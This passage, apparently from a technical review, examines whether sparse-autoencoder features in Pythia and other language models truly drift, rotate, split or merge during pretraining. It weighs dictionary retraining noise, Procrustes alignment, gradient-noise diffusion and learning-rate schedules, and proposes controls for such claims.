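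Comparing the direction of movement is more sensitive than comparing its amount. If the model moved a feature, separate refits should move the latent's column the same way, while random movement from retraining should differ between refits. In the example with the 18-degree turn, the displacements from two independent refits would have a cosine of about 0.18. For activations with 896 dimensions, as in this release, chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.03, so the shared movement would stand out even for a single latent. The release includes four real and four null chains at layer 18 for this kind of test. The null chains are necessary here too, because a base dictionary that hadn't finished training would also move the same way in every refit.

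### Different dictionaries for the same model

Dictionaries trained separately can differ much more than a dictionary moves during a warm-started null step. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries with 32,768 latents on the output of one feed-forward block in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents one-to-one to maximize the average cosine, once using encoder rows and once using decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

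Two dictionaries trained from different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. The cosines fell into two groups, one of close counterparts and one of essentially unrelated pairs. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the others. For a dictionary with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the shared fraction was 30%.

Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between dictionaries trained from different seeds falls when they have more latents or more active latents per token, and rises with longer training. ReLU dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty agree more across seeds than TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of latents active. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller ReLU dictionaries and found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

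A shared starting point can also make dictionaries look more alike. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They suspect that another group's success in matching those dictionaries across layers depended on the shared seed. A warm start can therefore make features look too stable, because the new dictionary inherits its columns, or too mobile, because of the retraining.

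Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer an explanation for part of the disagreement. They estimate the probability that each latent has a similar counterpart in a separately trained dictionary. The latents that reappear carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Most of the others are rare and respond to surface details of the text, and removing any one of them has little effect. In a synthetic model where the true features are known, some features occupy several dimensions. Dictionaries trained on this model with different seeds recover the correct subspace for these features but divide it into different latents.

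If a feature fills a plane, one dictionary might cover it with columns at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and another with columns at 30, 90 and 150. Both would reconstruct the plane about equally well, so retraining the dictionary could turn every column by 30 degrees without any change in the network. That rotation would show up in a comparison of the columns but not of the planes they span.

### Reconstruction settles before the columns do

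Researchers usually use reconstruction error to judge whether a dictionary has trained long enough. Two ICML 2026 papers show that this error is a poor guide to whether the columns have settled. Both compare dictionaries trained from different seeds and score their agreement against a baseline of dictionaries with random directions as columns. Even in these random dictionaries, a column's similarity to its nearest match is well above zero, as the earlier formula √(2 ln F / d) implies.

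In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studies a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, with 128-dimensional activations. The dictionaries' reconstruction error levels off within 20 epochs (passes through the data). At that point, the average cosine between each dictionary column and its nearest match in a dictionary trained from another random seed is still at chance. It climbs for more than 1,000 epochs before leveling off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random value.

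In layer 21 of Pythia-410M, the agreement ends up at 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value. If the random value is 0.11 to 0.13, as is typical for dictionaries with a few thousand latents in 1,024 dimensions, the average cosine is roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The average column would then be more than 50 degrees from its nearest counterpart in another dictionary for the same unchanged model. This average combines the two groups that Paulo and Belrose found, so many individual latents may agree much better.

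Liu also describes a false sign of stability. Some training recipes restart latents that have stopped firing. In the arithmetic model, these restarts made agreement between seeds jump to 0.888 at epoch 10, but agreement then fell below that of dictionaries trained without restarts.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a similar gap when researchers train dictionaries on a limited number of stored activations. Reconstruction can look converged while the similarity of decoder columns is within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training makes the columns agree more, but agreement in when features fire and how they affect the model lags behind. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that a dictionary's functional behavior doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

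These results suggest another explanation for what looks like feature drift. Even if the model had stopped changing, a warm-started dictionary could reconstruct activations well from early on while its columns kept rotating for a long time.

### What SAE-Track's reverse run can and can't rule out

Retraining the dictionary could account for some of the movement that SAE-Track measures. In the Pythia-410M schedule that Xu and colleagues give as an example, the first dictionary trains on 300 million tokens and the next 56 train on about 800 million in total. Even if the model had stayed frozen at step 0, training on those 800 million tokens would presumably still have rotated the dictionary's columns, by an unknown amount.

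Xu and colleagues acknowledge that two dictionaries trained on the same activations can diverge. They had two dictionaries for the final checkpoint, one from the chain and one trained from scratch, but compared them only on loss, reconstruction error, explained variance and the number of active latents. These measures can look converged while the dictionaries' columns still differ. In SAE-Track's favor, it uses ReLU dictionaries with a sparsity penalty, the type that Paulo and Belrose found more stable.

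They also ran the chain in reverse to check whether the apparent convergence came from a shortage of latents. In a forward chain, the simple features of early checkpoints might take up most of the latents and leave too few for the complex features that appear later. In the backward chain, the finished model's features take up latents first. The curves are similar in both directions, which is good evidence against this explanation.

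Similar curves from chains run in both directions aren't evidence against movement from retraining. If each round of retraining turned every dictionary column slightly at random, the cosine with the final direction would be lowest at the earliest checkpoints in both chains, because the same number of rounds separates the first and last checkpoints in each.

The reverse run could still serve as a control. When the backward chain reaches the first checkpoint, it describes the same model that the forward chain started from. If the columns only followed the model's features, they should return to their original positions. Any remaining distance must come from the dictionary, including latents that switched to another feature along the way. Xu and colleagues don't report this comparison, although it needs no further training.

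### Are the near-chance cosines at step 1,000 just noise?

*Features have life history. And we should care* trains each dictionary from scratch, so its risk is poor estimation and not accumulated movement. Its choices tend toward low agreement between seeds. It uses TopK dictionaries with 49,152 latents for Pythia-160M and 256,000 training activations each, about one for every 31,000 tokens in Paulo and Belrose's experiment. (An appendix gives the budget as 128,000, which would be smaller still.)

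If each column is an imperfect estimate of a true direction, the measured cosine between an early and a late column is roughly

cos(model's turn) × r(early) × r(late),

where r is the cosine between a fitted column and the direction it estimates. Suppose r is 0.7 at every checkpoint and the model never moves. The cosine with the final column would then be 0.49 at every earlier checkpoint and 1 at the last, where the column is compared with itself. The reported cosines instead start near chance and rise over training, so constant noise can't explain them. But noise that shrinks could, if features in a barely trained model are harder to estimate.

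One reason to doubt that noise explains everything is that the firing patterns at step 1,000 already match the final ones well. When two latents fire on the same tokens with the same strength, minimizing reconstruction error pulls both columns toward the same target, whatever the other latents leave unexplained on those tokens. Matching firing patterns in an unchanged model should therefore usually come with similar columns, if training lasts long enough. Paulo and Belrose's data fit this, since the encoder and decoder similarities of their pairs were strongly correlated. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also found that agreement in firing lags behind agreement in columns, the reverse of the pattern in the carriers. The argument isn't conclusive, because the carriers were chosen for their stable firing.

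The other reason comes from the crosscoder of Ge and colleagues, in which directions before and after step 1,000 are also nearly perpendicular. A crosscoder fits all checkpoints at once, so its directions for different checkpoints don't come from separate training runs. Different seeds therefore can't explain the angle, although it is still hard to interpret because many features are only weakly present before that step. The joint fit also makes the gradual rotation that Ge and colleagues find after step 1,000 the pretraining evidence least exposed to the retraining problem.

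*Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* shows that crosscoders need their own null tests. Its main comparison counts latents that appear specific to either a base model or a version trained on math by reinforcement learning. When both sides received identical activations from the base model, none of 12 crosscoders produced any such latents. When the two sides received activations from the same base model on different halves of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many as in the main comparison. These apparent differences recurred across seeds, so reproducibility alone doesn't show that a difference comes from the model. Ge and colleagues avoid the problem of mismatched text by running the same tokens through every checkpoint. However, the identical-activation test counts latents and doesn't measure how far a column would turn.

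The researchers repeated their analysis with other initializations and found that the number of carriers varied by at most 12%, but they don't report how well the carriers' columns agree between runs. Training a second dictionary at step 1,000 with a new seed would measure this agreement and mostly settle the question for the carriers. If their columns agree closely between the two dictionaries, the low cosine with the final columns must come from the model. If they hardly agree, the low cosine is weak evidence of drift.

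### Controls for a drift claim

None of the three Pythia studies reports the cosines between two dictionaries for the same checkpoint. A sound claim that features drift would need that comparison, along with several others:

- **A null chain of equal length.** It should use the same warm start, token budget and number of retraining rounds as the real chain, with the model frozen. Running it at both an early and a late checkpoint would show whether the noise changes over training.
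- **Several dictionary seeds for both chains**, so that the null has a known spread and researchers can check whether separate refits move a latent in the same direction.
- **Two baselines for cosines**, one from random dictionaries and one from unrelated latents in the real ones.
- **The same treatment of dead and restarted latents in both chains.** Dead latents make a dictionary look still, and restarts can briefly make separate dictionaries look alike.
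- **Firing patterns on held-out text**, with the same text for every checkpoint.
- **Subspace comparisons**, in case a group of columns has turned within a plane or larger subspace that stayed in place.
- **A null for the transplant.** Before blaming the model for the damage done by step-1,000 columns, researchers should insert columns from a second dictionary for the final checkpoint, matched by firing pattern. If those columns do similar damage, the original result says little about training.
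- **Repeated training runs of the model**, for claims that a particular training method causes a particular movement. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reviews recent work on how reinforcement learning changes a model's internals and finds no study that compares its effect with the variation between repeated runs. In one case it cites, the feature with the strongest effect ranked first in only one of five runs. A claim that features moved during one specific run doesn't need this control.

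## Do features move together, and what keeps them moving?

Feature directions from step 1,000 no longer work in the finished Pythia models. Either features moved separately, or the whole activation space rotated and carried them along. The most direct evidence comes from *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author preprint that compares two checkpoints of one training run. A single rotation corrects most of the mismatch between them, though the measure of correction is lenient.

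### Rotations that leave the output unchanged

The simplest network that allows such a turn has two weight matrices and no nonlinearity. The matrix U turns an input x into a hidden activation h = Ux, and W turns that into the output y = WUx. Take any rotation matrix Q, for which QᵀQ = I, and replace

U → QU and W → WQᵀ.

The hidden activation becomes Qh, so every feature direction turns by Q. The output is WQᵀQUx = WUx, exactly as before.

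The output would also stay the same if Q stretched the space, as long as W undid the stretching. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, rules this out because stretching changes the sum, whereas rotation doesn't. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, work out all the best solutions when this network learns to reproduce its input under weight decay. Apart from reflections, these solutions differ only by a rotation of the hidden space.

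A function such as ReLU would break the symmetry if it acted directly on a transformer's residual stream, but none does. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers, describes the symmetry as multiplying every matrix that writes to the stream by R on its output side and every matrix that reads from it by Rᵀ on its input side. Every layer must use the same R because each layer adds its output to what earlier layers wrote.

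Normalization limits which rotations leave the network's function unchanged. RMSNorm, which many transformers apply before each layer, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so it doesn't affect the divisor, but the gains treat coordinates differently. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that if the gains are distinct and stay in place, the only remaining rotations and reflections are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. For LayerNorm, the variant used in Pythia, the paper allows only reorderings and a flip of all signs at once.

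Multiplying the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices restores the full symmetry, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to rewrite LayerNorm correspondingly. A rotated network with the same outputs therefore still exists, but its weights are not just rotated copies of the old ones, and weight decay may favour one version over another.

The optimizer also affects how feature directions move. If a network is rotated before training, plain gradient descent follows the same path as it would have without the rotation, only rotated. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, and those estimates depend on the choice of axes. Two networks that differ only by a rotation therefore stop being equivalent once they are trained further with Adam.

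Finally, input and output weights can hold directions in place. If these weights are frozen, the directions they use can't turn without changing the output. Ordinary training updates them, but rotating the residual stream still requires the embeddings of the whole vocabulary to turn together. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) lists parameter tying, along with LayerNorm and biases, among the choices that reduce the ideal symmetry. Tying the embedding and unembedding, so that one matrix serves as both, still allows the entire stream to rotate but prevents the two ends of the network from turning by different amounts.

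### Fitting one rotation to two checkpoints

*Procrustes alignment* finds the rotation that best carries one set of vectors onto another. Run the same text through both checkpoints and store the activations as matrices A and B, with one row per token and the average row subtracted. Then look for the orthogonal matrix R that minimizes

‖BR − A‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The solution takes one matrix decomposition: write BᵀA as PSVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, and set R = PVᵀ. The fit uses activations only. Retraining a dictionary can't inflate the result, which is a real advantage over the cosines between decoder columns.

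McCann compares the 512-dimensional activations at layer 3 of Pythia-70M at training steps 3,000 and 143,000. A sparse dictionary has an explained variance of 0.907 on the checkpoint it was trained on. The explained variance drops to −0.86 when the dictionary is applied unchanged to the other checkpoint, which means its squared error is 1.86 times that of always predicting the average activation. Applying a single rotation to the activations raises the same dictionary's explained variance to 0.73.

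McCann also tests a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that reads strings of three kinds of brackets and tracks how they nest. Its activations have 64 dimensions, and the comparison runs from step 30,000 to 58,000 at seven places in the network.

| | Pythia-70M, layer 3 | Bracket model, seven sites |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, dictionary moved unchanged | −0.86 | 0.90 to 0.95 |
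| Explained variance after one rotation | 0.73 | 0.98 to 0.999 |
| ‖R − I‖ | 16.81 | 10.4 at the input, about 3 at late sites |

The last row measures how far R is from the identity matrix I, which leaves everything in place. Because RᵀR = I,

‖R − I‖² = tr(RᵀR) − 2 tr R + tr I = 2d − 2 tr R,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. For d = 512 and ‖R − I‖ = 16.81, the trace is about 371, so the average diagonal entry is 0.72. Each diagonal entry is the cosine between one axis and its rotated version. The trace is the same for any choice of perpendicular axes, so 0.72 is also the average cosine for a direction chosen at random. That corresponds to a turn of about 44 degrees.

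For comparison, a random rotation has a trace near zero and a distance from the identity of √(2 × 512) = 32. Nine separately trained Pythia-70M models differ from one another by an average of 31.99. A model at the end of training is therefore much closer to its own state at step 3,000 than to one trained from different random weights.

The ratio of 16.81 to 32 compares two distances, so the preprint is wrong to describe it as "about 50% of the SO(d) volume", meaning half of the space of possible rotations. The trace of a random rotation in 512 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1, so nearly all rotations lie very close to a distance of 32. The share with a trace of 371 or more is effectively zero.

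### How much of the change is shared?

In Pythia-70M, the rotation recovers 1.59 of the 1.77 points of explained variance that were lost, or 90%. No rigid rotation explains the remaining gap, from 0.73 to 0.907, which still leaves the unexplained share of the variance at nearly three times its original level, 27% instead of 9%. Some of the gap may come from activations that grew or shrank overall, which a rotation can't correct. The rest could come from features that moved separately or that exist at only one of the two checkpoints.

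The 90% figure warrants more caution because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without capturing any of the features in them. In McCann's own control for the bracket model, random noise that matched the real activations in average and covariance (how much they vary along each direction) scored 0.94 to 0.98 at sites inside the network. So a rotation that only lines up the directions of greatest variance could restore most of the explained variance, whether or not individual features line up.

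Firing patterns are a stricter test, but the preprint reports them only between separately trained models. Applying one Pythia-70M model's dictionary to another gave average firing correlations of 0.01 to 0.08, depending on the layer. A single rotation raised these averages to between 0.25 and 0.44, and raised the share of latents with a correlation above 0.5 to between 15% and 51%. At most sites, though, the majority of latents still did not exceed 0.5. Measuring firing correlations between checkpoints would reveal much more about feature movement than explained variance does.

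McCann also reports that decoder columns from dictionaries for different Pythia-70M models match with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. This is odd because, if a random rotation separates the models' activations, the columns should differ by that rotation too, and the best matches should have cosines of roughly 0.18. The columns may match so closely because the dictionaries started from the same random weights and hardly changed during training, which used only 65,536 tokens of text. Dictionaries that learned so little would be poor evidence about features, though this wouldn't affect the fitted rotation.

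The size of the rotation can also be misleading, because Procrustes alignment weights all dimensions equally, including those where activations barely vary. At the bracket model's input site, for example, the distance is 10.4 in 64 dimensions, which means an average cosine of 0.16, or a turn of 81 degrees. Yet the unrotated dictionary still explains at least 90% of the variance there, while rotations of about this size between separately trained bracket models push the variance explained below zero.

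The likely reason is that the input activations combine only nine token embeddings and six position signals, so they span at most 15 of the 64 dimensions. The data don't determine R in the other 49. If the fitting routine fills those in at random, the distance will be near √(2 × 49) = 9.9 even when nothing has moved. McCann instead interprets the decline with depth as drift concentrated at the input and damped near the output. In Pythia-70M, the activations at layer 3 should fill many more dimensions, but they don't fill them evenly, so 44 degrees is an average over directions in space, not over features.

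In another Pythia model, at least one direction didn't follow the general rotation. *Learning to Read Out* tests whether Pythia-1B prefers the verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". With final-layer activations from step 1,000, the unembedding matrix from that step gives the right verb the higher score 80% of the time. Using the finished model's matrix on the same activations, without any rotation, raises accuracy to 92.5%. Rotating the finished matrix to match the early one as closely as possible cuts accuracy to 56.6%, barely above chance. The best rotation for the matrix as a whole therefore turned the agreement direction away from the one that works on the early activations. This is one grammatical task at the very end of the network, but if all directions had rotated together, the rotation should have raised accuracy.

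McCann acknowledges that the Pythia comparison covers only one pair of checkpoints, at one layer of one model. It also starts at step 3,000, after the reorganization near step 1,000. The comparison supports a large shared rotation over the remaining 98% of training, along with other changes. Fitting R at every layer would take little work and provide more evidence. If the network is moving along the exact symmetry of the residual stream, the same R should work at every layer.

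### Gradient noise

A symmetry allows movement without causing it, because the loss is the same for every rotated version of a solution and its gradient therefore has no component pointing from one version to another. Something other than the average gradient must move the network between these versions. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) makes a related point about attention, where queries and keys can rotate together within each head. If training is modeled as frictionless motion, each such symmetry gives a conserved quantity analogous to angular momentum.

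One candidate is the randomness of training itself. Each step uses a small sample of the data, so its gradient differs from the average gradient. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov calculate the effect for the two-layer linear network, trained on one example at a time after it has already reached its best loss. They split each movement of the weights into two parts:

- *Normal* movement leads away from the set of best solutions. The loss rises in that direction, so the gradient pulls the weights back, and they fluctuate around the set without getting far from it. In the hidden space, this briefly changes the lengths of activations and the angles between them.
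- *Tangent* movement runs along the set. Nothing pulls the weights back, so small random steps add up to a random walk, or diffusion. In the hidden space, each tangent step is a rigid rotation.

The tangent part of the gradient is zero exactly on the set and grows with distance from it, so the network can diffuse only because it is always slightly off. This determines how the effect depends on the learning rate η. Squared step sizes are proportional to η², and the squared distance from the set is proportional to η, so diffusion is proportional to η³. For n-dimensional inputs that vary equally in all directions, and weight decay of strength γ, the mean squared turn per training step, in radians squared, is

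η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (8(1 − γ)).

With the values from the researchers' simulation (n = 10, γ = 0.04 and η = 0.005), this rate is 4.5 × 10⁻¹². A turn of one radian (57 degrees) would then take over 200 billion steps, while Pythia's entire training took 143,000. These numbers don't carry over to a language model. The linear network's errors nearly vanish when weight decay is weak, which is why γ appears to the fourth power. A language model can never predict every next token, so its gradients are always noisy. The calculation still shows that a real mechanism can be far too slow to matter, and nobody has estimated the rate for a transformer.

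The theory also predicts that the representation of a frequent input drifts more slowly than those of other inputs. If one input appears with probability 0.5 among random others, the formula for high-dimensional inputs puts its drift rate at 46% of theirs. This is compatible with a rigid rotation, because a rotation can turn some directions less than others. In three dimensions, for example, a vector near the axis hardly moves. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov wanted to explain why responses to familiar odors change more slowly in mice. The corresponding prediction for a language model is that frequently active features turn less than rare ones.

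*Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* extends the calculation to four kinds of networks, including two whose learning rules imitate synapses. In all four, inputs that the network has learned to ignore still cause the representations of the inputs it uses to drift. An example disturbs the weights only if it contains both a relevant and an irrelevant part. Drift is faster when the irrelevant part has more variance or more dimensions. The paper also shows that the η³ rule doesn't hold if the noise already has a tangent component at the best solutions, in which case diffusion is proportional to η².

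In networks with nonlinearities, noise can cause drift that isn't a rotation, so features don't necessarily move together. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) continues training small ReLU autoencoders on random inputs and tracks the similarity between the representations of every pair of stimuli. A common rotation would leave these similarities unchanged, but they keep changing and never settle into one pattern.

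It is also uncertain how far this applies to pretraining. These studies follow the neuroscience definition of *representational drift*. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a change in the representation of a task without a change in performance on it. The change must also accumulate instead of reverting to its starting point. During pretraining the loss is still falling, so the network hasn't reached a set of best solutions and its representations can change for other reasons. A single feature can keep its firing pattern while everything around it improves. That loosely fits the idea of drift, but the equations don't describe this situation.

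### New features next to old ones

One of those other reasons is that the network keeps learning. Many features form only from about step 1,000 onwards, and in superposition a new feature adds cross-talk to some old ones. Turning the old features slightly away from the new one could reduce that cross-talk. This movement would be directed and, unlike a common rotation, would change the angles between features.

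None of the Pythia studies tests this idea. The nearest evidence is in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*. Si and Qin (2026) trained an image classifier on a sequence of tasks and a recurrent network on 18 cognitive tasks. With replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into later training, both networks could still do the earlier tasks, but their representations of those tasks changed. In the recurrent network, nearly all accuracies stayed at or above 95%. The correlation between its activity on an old task at two points in training fell steadily as it learned more tasks in between, reaching 0.59 at the largest separation.

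More tasks also mean more training steps, so diffusion alone could produce that decline. In a second experiment on the image classifier, Si and Qin added a penalty that held the first task's representation in place during replay. The penalty reduced drift and preserved accuracy on the first task, but it made the network worse at learning new ones. This suggests that at least some of the drift made room for new learning, though Si and Qin acknowledge that the penalty might also have restricted the network in other ways.

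In the image classifier, the similarities between images changed much less than the activation vectors for individual images. This would be expected if much of the movement is shared, so new learning may cause both shared and separate movement. Evidence from brains that new learning causes drift is mixed. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite an experiment where exposing mice to new environments slowed the drift of their representation of a familiar one.

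### Output weights that are still changing

A feature in the last layer affects predictions only through the unembedding matrix, which is learning too. A token's score is the inner product h · w, where h is the final activation and w is the token's row in that matrix. Between two checkpoints the score changes by

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw.

The three terms cancel if h and w turn together. If w turns independently of h, training will turn h to match, so a change in output weights can also turn hidden features.

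Pythia's unembedding changes most around step 1,000, about 1% of the way through training. *Learning to Read Out* finds the largest changes in OLMo-2-7B, which has a different design and training recipe, 1% to 3% of the way through the first training stage. But the measures may line up at that peak by chance (p = 0.12), and OLMo's unembedding matrix grows more gradually than Pythia's.

The researchers also trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding, which was set to a quarter, one or four times the normal rate. The unembedding's typical feature reached full strength at step 128, 64 and 32, respectively. Halving the warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, had no such effect. So the unembedding's own learning rate partly determines when its features reach full strength, though there was only one run per condition.

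This makes output weights a plausible cause of the sharp turn near step 1,000. They can't easily explain McCann's 44 degrees, because the reorganization in Pythia ends before step 3,000. The experiment also didn't test the key link, whether hidden feature directions turned earlier when the unembedding learned faster.

### The learning rate

All of these causes act through the learning rate, which scales every update. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) measured how it affects representations during fine-tuning. They trained four models with about a billion parameters each on the same data at different learning rates and compared them at equal training loss. At each layer, they took the subspace spanned by the few directions in which the residual stream varies most and computed its average angle to the original model's subspace.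 Higher learning rates rotated the subspace further.

A large step causes more rotation for each unit of improvement in the loss than a small one, because the angle grows roughly in proportion to the step size while the loss improves less and less as the step gets longer. The measure misses any rotation within the subspace, so features could have turned more than it shows. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to examine feature drift in one of the models, Gemma 3, and found the same pattern.

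In pretraining, the learning rate η usually falls over time. Pythia's rises until step 1,430 and then follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak. This decay alone would make features seem to settle. The following estimates leave out the short warmup and assume that the cause of the movement has constant strength throughout training. If movement is directed and proportional to η, only 24% of it happens in the second half of training. If features diffuse instead, the second half contributes 11% of the mean squared displacement when diffusion is proportional to η², and 5% when it is proportional to η³. Xu and colleagues found that directions stabilize late in training, and *Features have life history. And we should care* found that changes between neighbouring checkpoints shrink over the run. A decaying learning rate could produce both results even if the features had no final positions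 to converge to.

The decay may also make features easier to move, which would partly counteract its first effect. As the learning rate falls, networks tend to move into regions where the loss curves more steeply, and a step of a given size disturbs them more there. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of SmolLM3-3B, whose learning rate stays constant for most of training and drops at the end. The rotation caused by a fixed amount of fine-tuning was steady during the constant phase and rose sharply once the rate began to drop. Features that have stopped moving by the end of pretraining may therefore be easier to move than they were before. The researchers find the link between decay and steepness convincing but don't claim to have proved that one causes the other.

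### Telling diffusion from directed change

If a direction diffuses, its typical angle from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. Under directed change, where something pushes it steadily one way, the angle grows in proportion to the number of steps. For small angles θ, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so doubling the interval doubles 1 − cosine under diffusion and quadruples it under directed change. For example, if checkpoints 5,000 steps apart have an average cosine of 0.98, the average at 10,000 steps should be about 0.96 under diffusion and 0.92 under directed change.

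A changing learning rate η would distort this comparison. One remedy is to replace the step count with a running sum of η² or η³ for diffusion, and of η for directed change. Another is to study only the constant-rate phase of training in models such as SmolLM3-3B. If directions turn at a steady pace during that phase and slow down only when the rate drops, the schedule is causing them to settle.

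Dictionaries also complicate this test. If researchers train each one separately, estimation error adds a fixed amount to 1 − cosine however short the interval, but they could measure that amount and subtract it. In a warm-started chain, retraining can cause a random walk, so growth with the square root of time might come from the dictionary rather than the model. Procrustes alignment avoids both problems. Researchers could fit R for many pairs of checkpoints and plot tr R / d, the average cosine, against the interval between them. This measures only the movement that features share, so it complements a crosscoder well.

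The most direct way to separate directed movement from noise is to repeat a stretch of training. Several copies start from the same checkpoint and optimizer state, and each trains on the same kind of data in a different order. Movement that all copies share is directed, and the spread between them comes from noise. If the displacements of one feature in two copies have a cosine of 0.8, about 80% of the squared displacement is directed. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov did this in simulation with more than 10,000 reruns from a single starting point and estimated the diffusion rate from the slope of the mean squared angle. A language model would need far fewer reruns, because each one provides thousands of features to average over.

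These branches could also test the individual causes. If gradient noise drives the movement, frequently active features should turn more slowly. If crowding drives it, old features should move away from the new ones that overlap with them most, after the common rotation is removed. If output weights drive it, freezing the unembedding in one branch should slow the features that feed into it.

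## Do features split and merge during training?

A feature's direction can drift only if the same feature exists at both the early and late checkpoints. Training can break this assumption by replacing one feature with several narrower ones (splitting) or several with one broader one (merging). It probably does both. But "splitting" also refers to two things a sparse dictionary can do when the model hasn't changed, and published studies of training include few of the controls needed to rule these out.

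### Three meanings of splitting

Suppose a dictionary has one latent for plural nouns. A dictionary with twice as many latents, trained on the same activations, might have one latent for plural nouns that name people and another for the rest. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model of this kind of splitting, the parent latent fires with activity z on inputs that fall into separate groups. Child i fires with activity z on group i and is inactive elsewhere. All the children write the parent's direction, so together they contribute exactly what the parent did. If child i has a share s of the parent's total squared activity, its co-activation with the parent is √s.

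Because of the square root, two equal children each have a co-activation of 0.71 with their parent, while five equal children each have 0.45. *Features have life history. And we should care* pairs latents one-to-one and discards pairs with a correlation below 0.5. For sparse latents, correlation is close to co-activation, so this method would record a latent that split into two equal halves between checkpoints as one surviving latent and one birth, and a latent that split into five equal parts as one death and five births.

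Suvorikova and colleagues replace one-to-one pairing with a *transport plan*, which divides each latent's squared activity among latents in the other dictionary so that the firing patterns match as closely as possible overall. In the model above, the plan gives each child exactly its share. If the children split again, the shares multiply, so a plan fitted directly from the first dictionary to the last matches the two plans chained through the middle dictionary. This property would suit a series of checkpoints, but they have applied the method only to dictionaries for one fixed model.

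Even there, they find partial matches that would look like changes during training. Two dictionaries trained from different seeds for a tiny story-writing model each have a latent that fires most on "mom", "dad" and "my". On text about families, the plan assigns 99% of the first latent's share of activity to the second, but this fills only 55% of the second's share. Someone who found this pair at two checkpoints might conclude that the feature had broadened.

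*Absorption* is a different effect, in which a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's tokens. Suppose a dictionary has a general latent for plural nouns and a specific one for the word "women", with perpendicular directions. Both should fire on "women", but the dictionary can reconstruct that token equally well if the "women" latent writes both directions and the plural latent stays inactive. If the plural feature is c times as strong as the specific one on these tokens, absorption lowers the total activity per unit of the specific feature from 1 + c to √(1 + c²), or from 2 to 1.41 when c = 1. The sparsity penalty therefore always favors absorption in this model. The plural latent then fails to fire on "women", although the network still represents the word as plural.

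Absorption can also look like drift. The "women" latent fires on the same tokens as before, in the same proportions, so its co-activation with its earlier version is 1. But its decoder column now points partly along the plural direction. Its cosine with the old column is 1/√(1 + c²). For c = 1, that is 0.71, a turn of 45 degrees. A study of checkpoints would record a feature with a stable meaning and a turning direction, even if the model hadn't changed. Since the penalty favors absorption, longer dictionary training could move many latents this way, which a null step should reveal.

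The third kind of splitting happens in the model, and it is the only kind that occurs during training. For example, a network might represent "firm" meaning a company and "firm" meaning solid along one direction early in training, and along two directions later. Its later layers can then treat the two senses differently.

### A gradual separation can look sudden

A split in the model has no natural starting moment. Let p and q be perpendicular directions of length one, and let the two child features lie along p + εq and p − εq. The cosine between them is

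(1 − ε²) / (1 + ε²).

At ε = 0 the two features share a single direction. At ε = 0.3 they are 33 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.83), and at ε = 1 they are perpendicular. If ε grows smoothly, so does the angle between them.

A dictionary has to describe this process with a whole number of latents. Suppose the feature occurs on 1% of tokens with strength 1, split evenly between the two kinds. A single latent along p leaves a squared error of ε² on each of these tokens, which averages 0.01ε² over all tokens. Two latents, one for each child, remove this error, but a dictionary of fixed width has to drop a latent elsewhere to make room. If dropping the least useful one raises the average error by 0.0009, the exchange reduces the total error only once ε exceeds 0.3. If ε rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 100,000 training steps, the best dictionary has one latent for this feature until step 30,000 and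 two afterwards, and the two columns are already 33 degrees apart when they first appear. The dictionaries would therefore show a sudden split even though the feature split gradually in the model.

The sparsity penalty can create a similar threshold. A dictionary might keep the latent along p and use a second latent along q to describe the difference. The second latent's best activity f minimizes (ε − f)² + λf, where λ is the strength of the penalty. This gives f = 0 until ε exceeds λ/2, and f = ε − λ/2 after that.

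These thresholds also depend on how common the feature is and how wide the dictionary is. In the fixed-width example, a feature that occurs a quarter as often would keep a single latent until ε = 0.6, when the cosine between its children has fallen to 0.47. A wider dictionary would split both features earlier. The order in which splits appear in a series of dictionaries could therefore reflect how common the features are rather than when the model separated them.

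The angle also doesn't determine when the model uses the children differently. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if later layers ignore p and respond linearly to q, the two children push the output in exactly opposite directions, however small ε is, so even two features with a cosine of 0.83 can have opposite effects.

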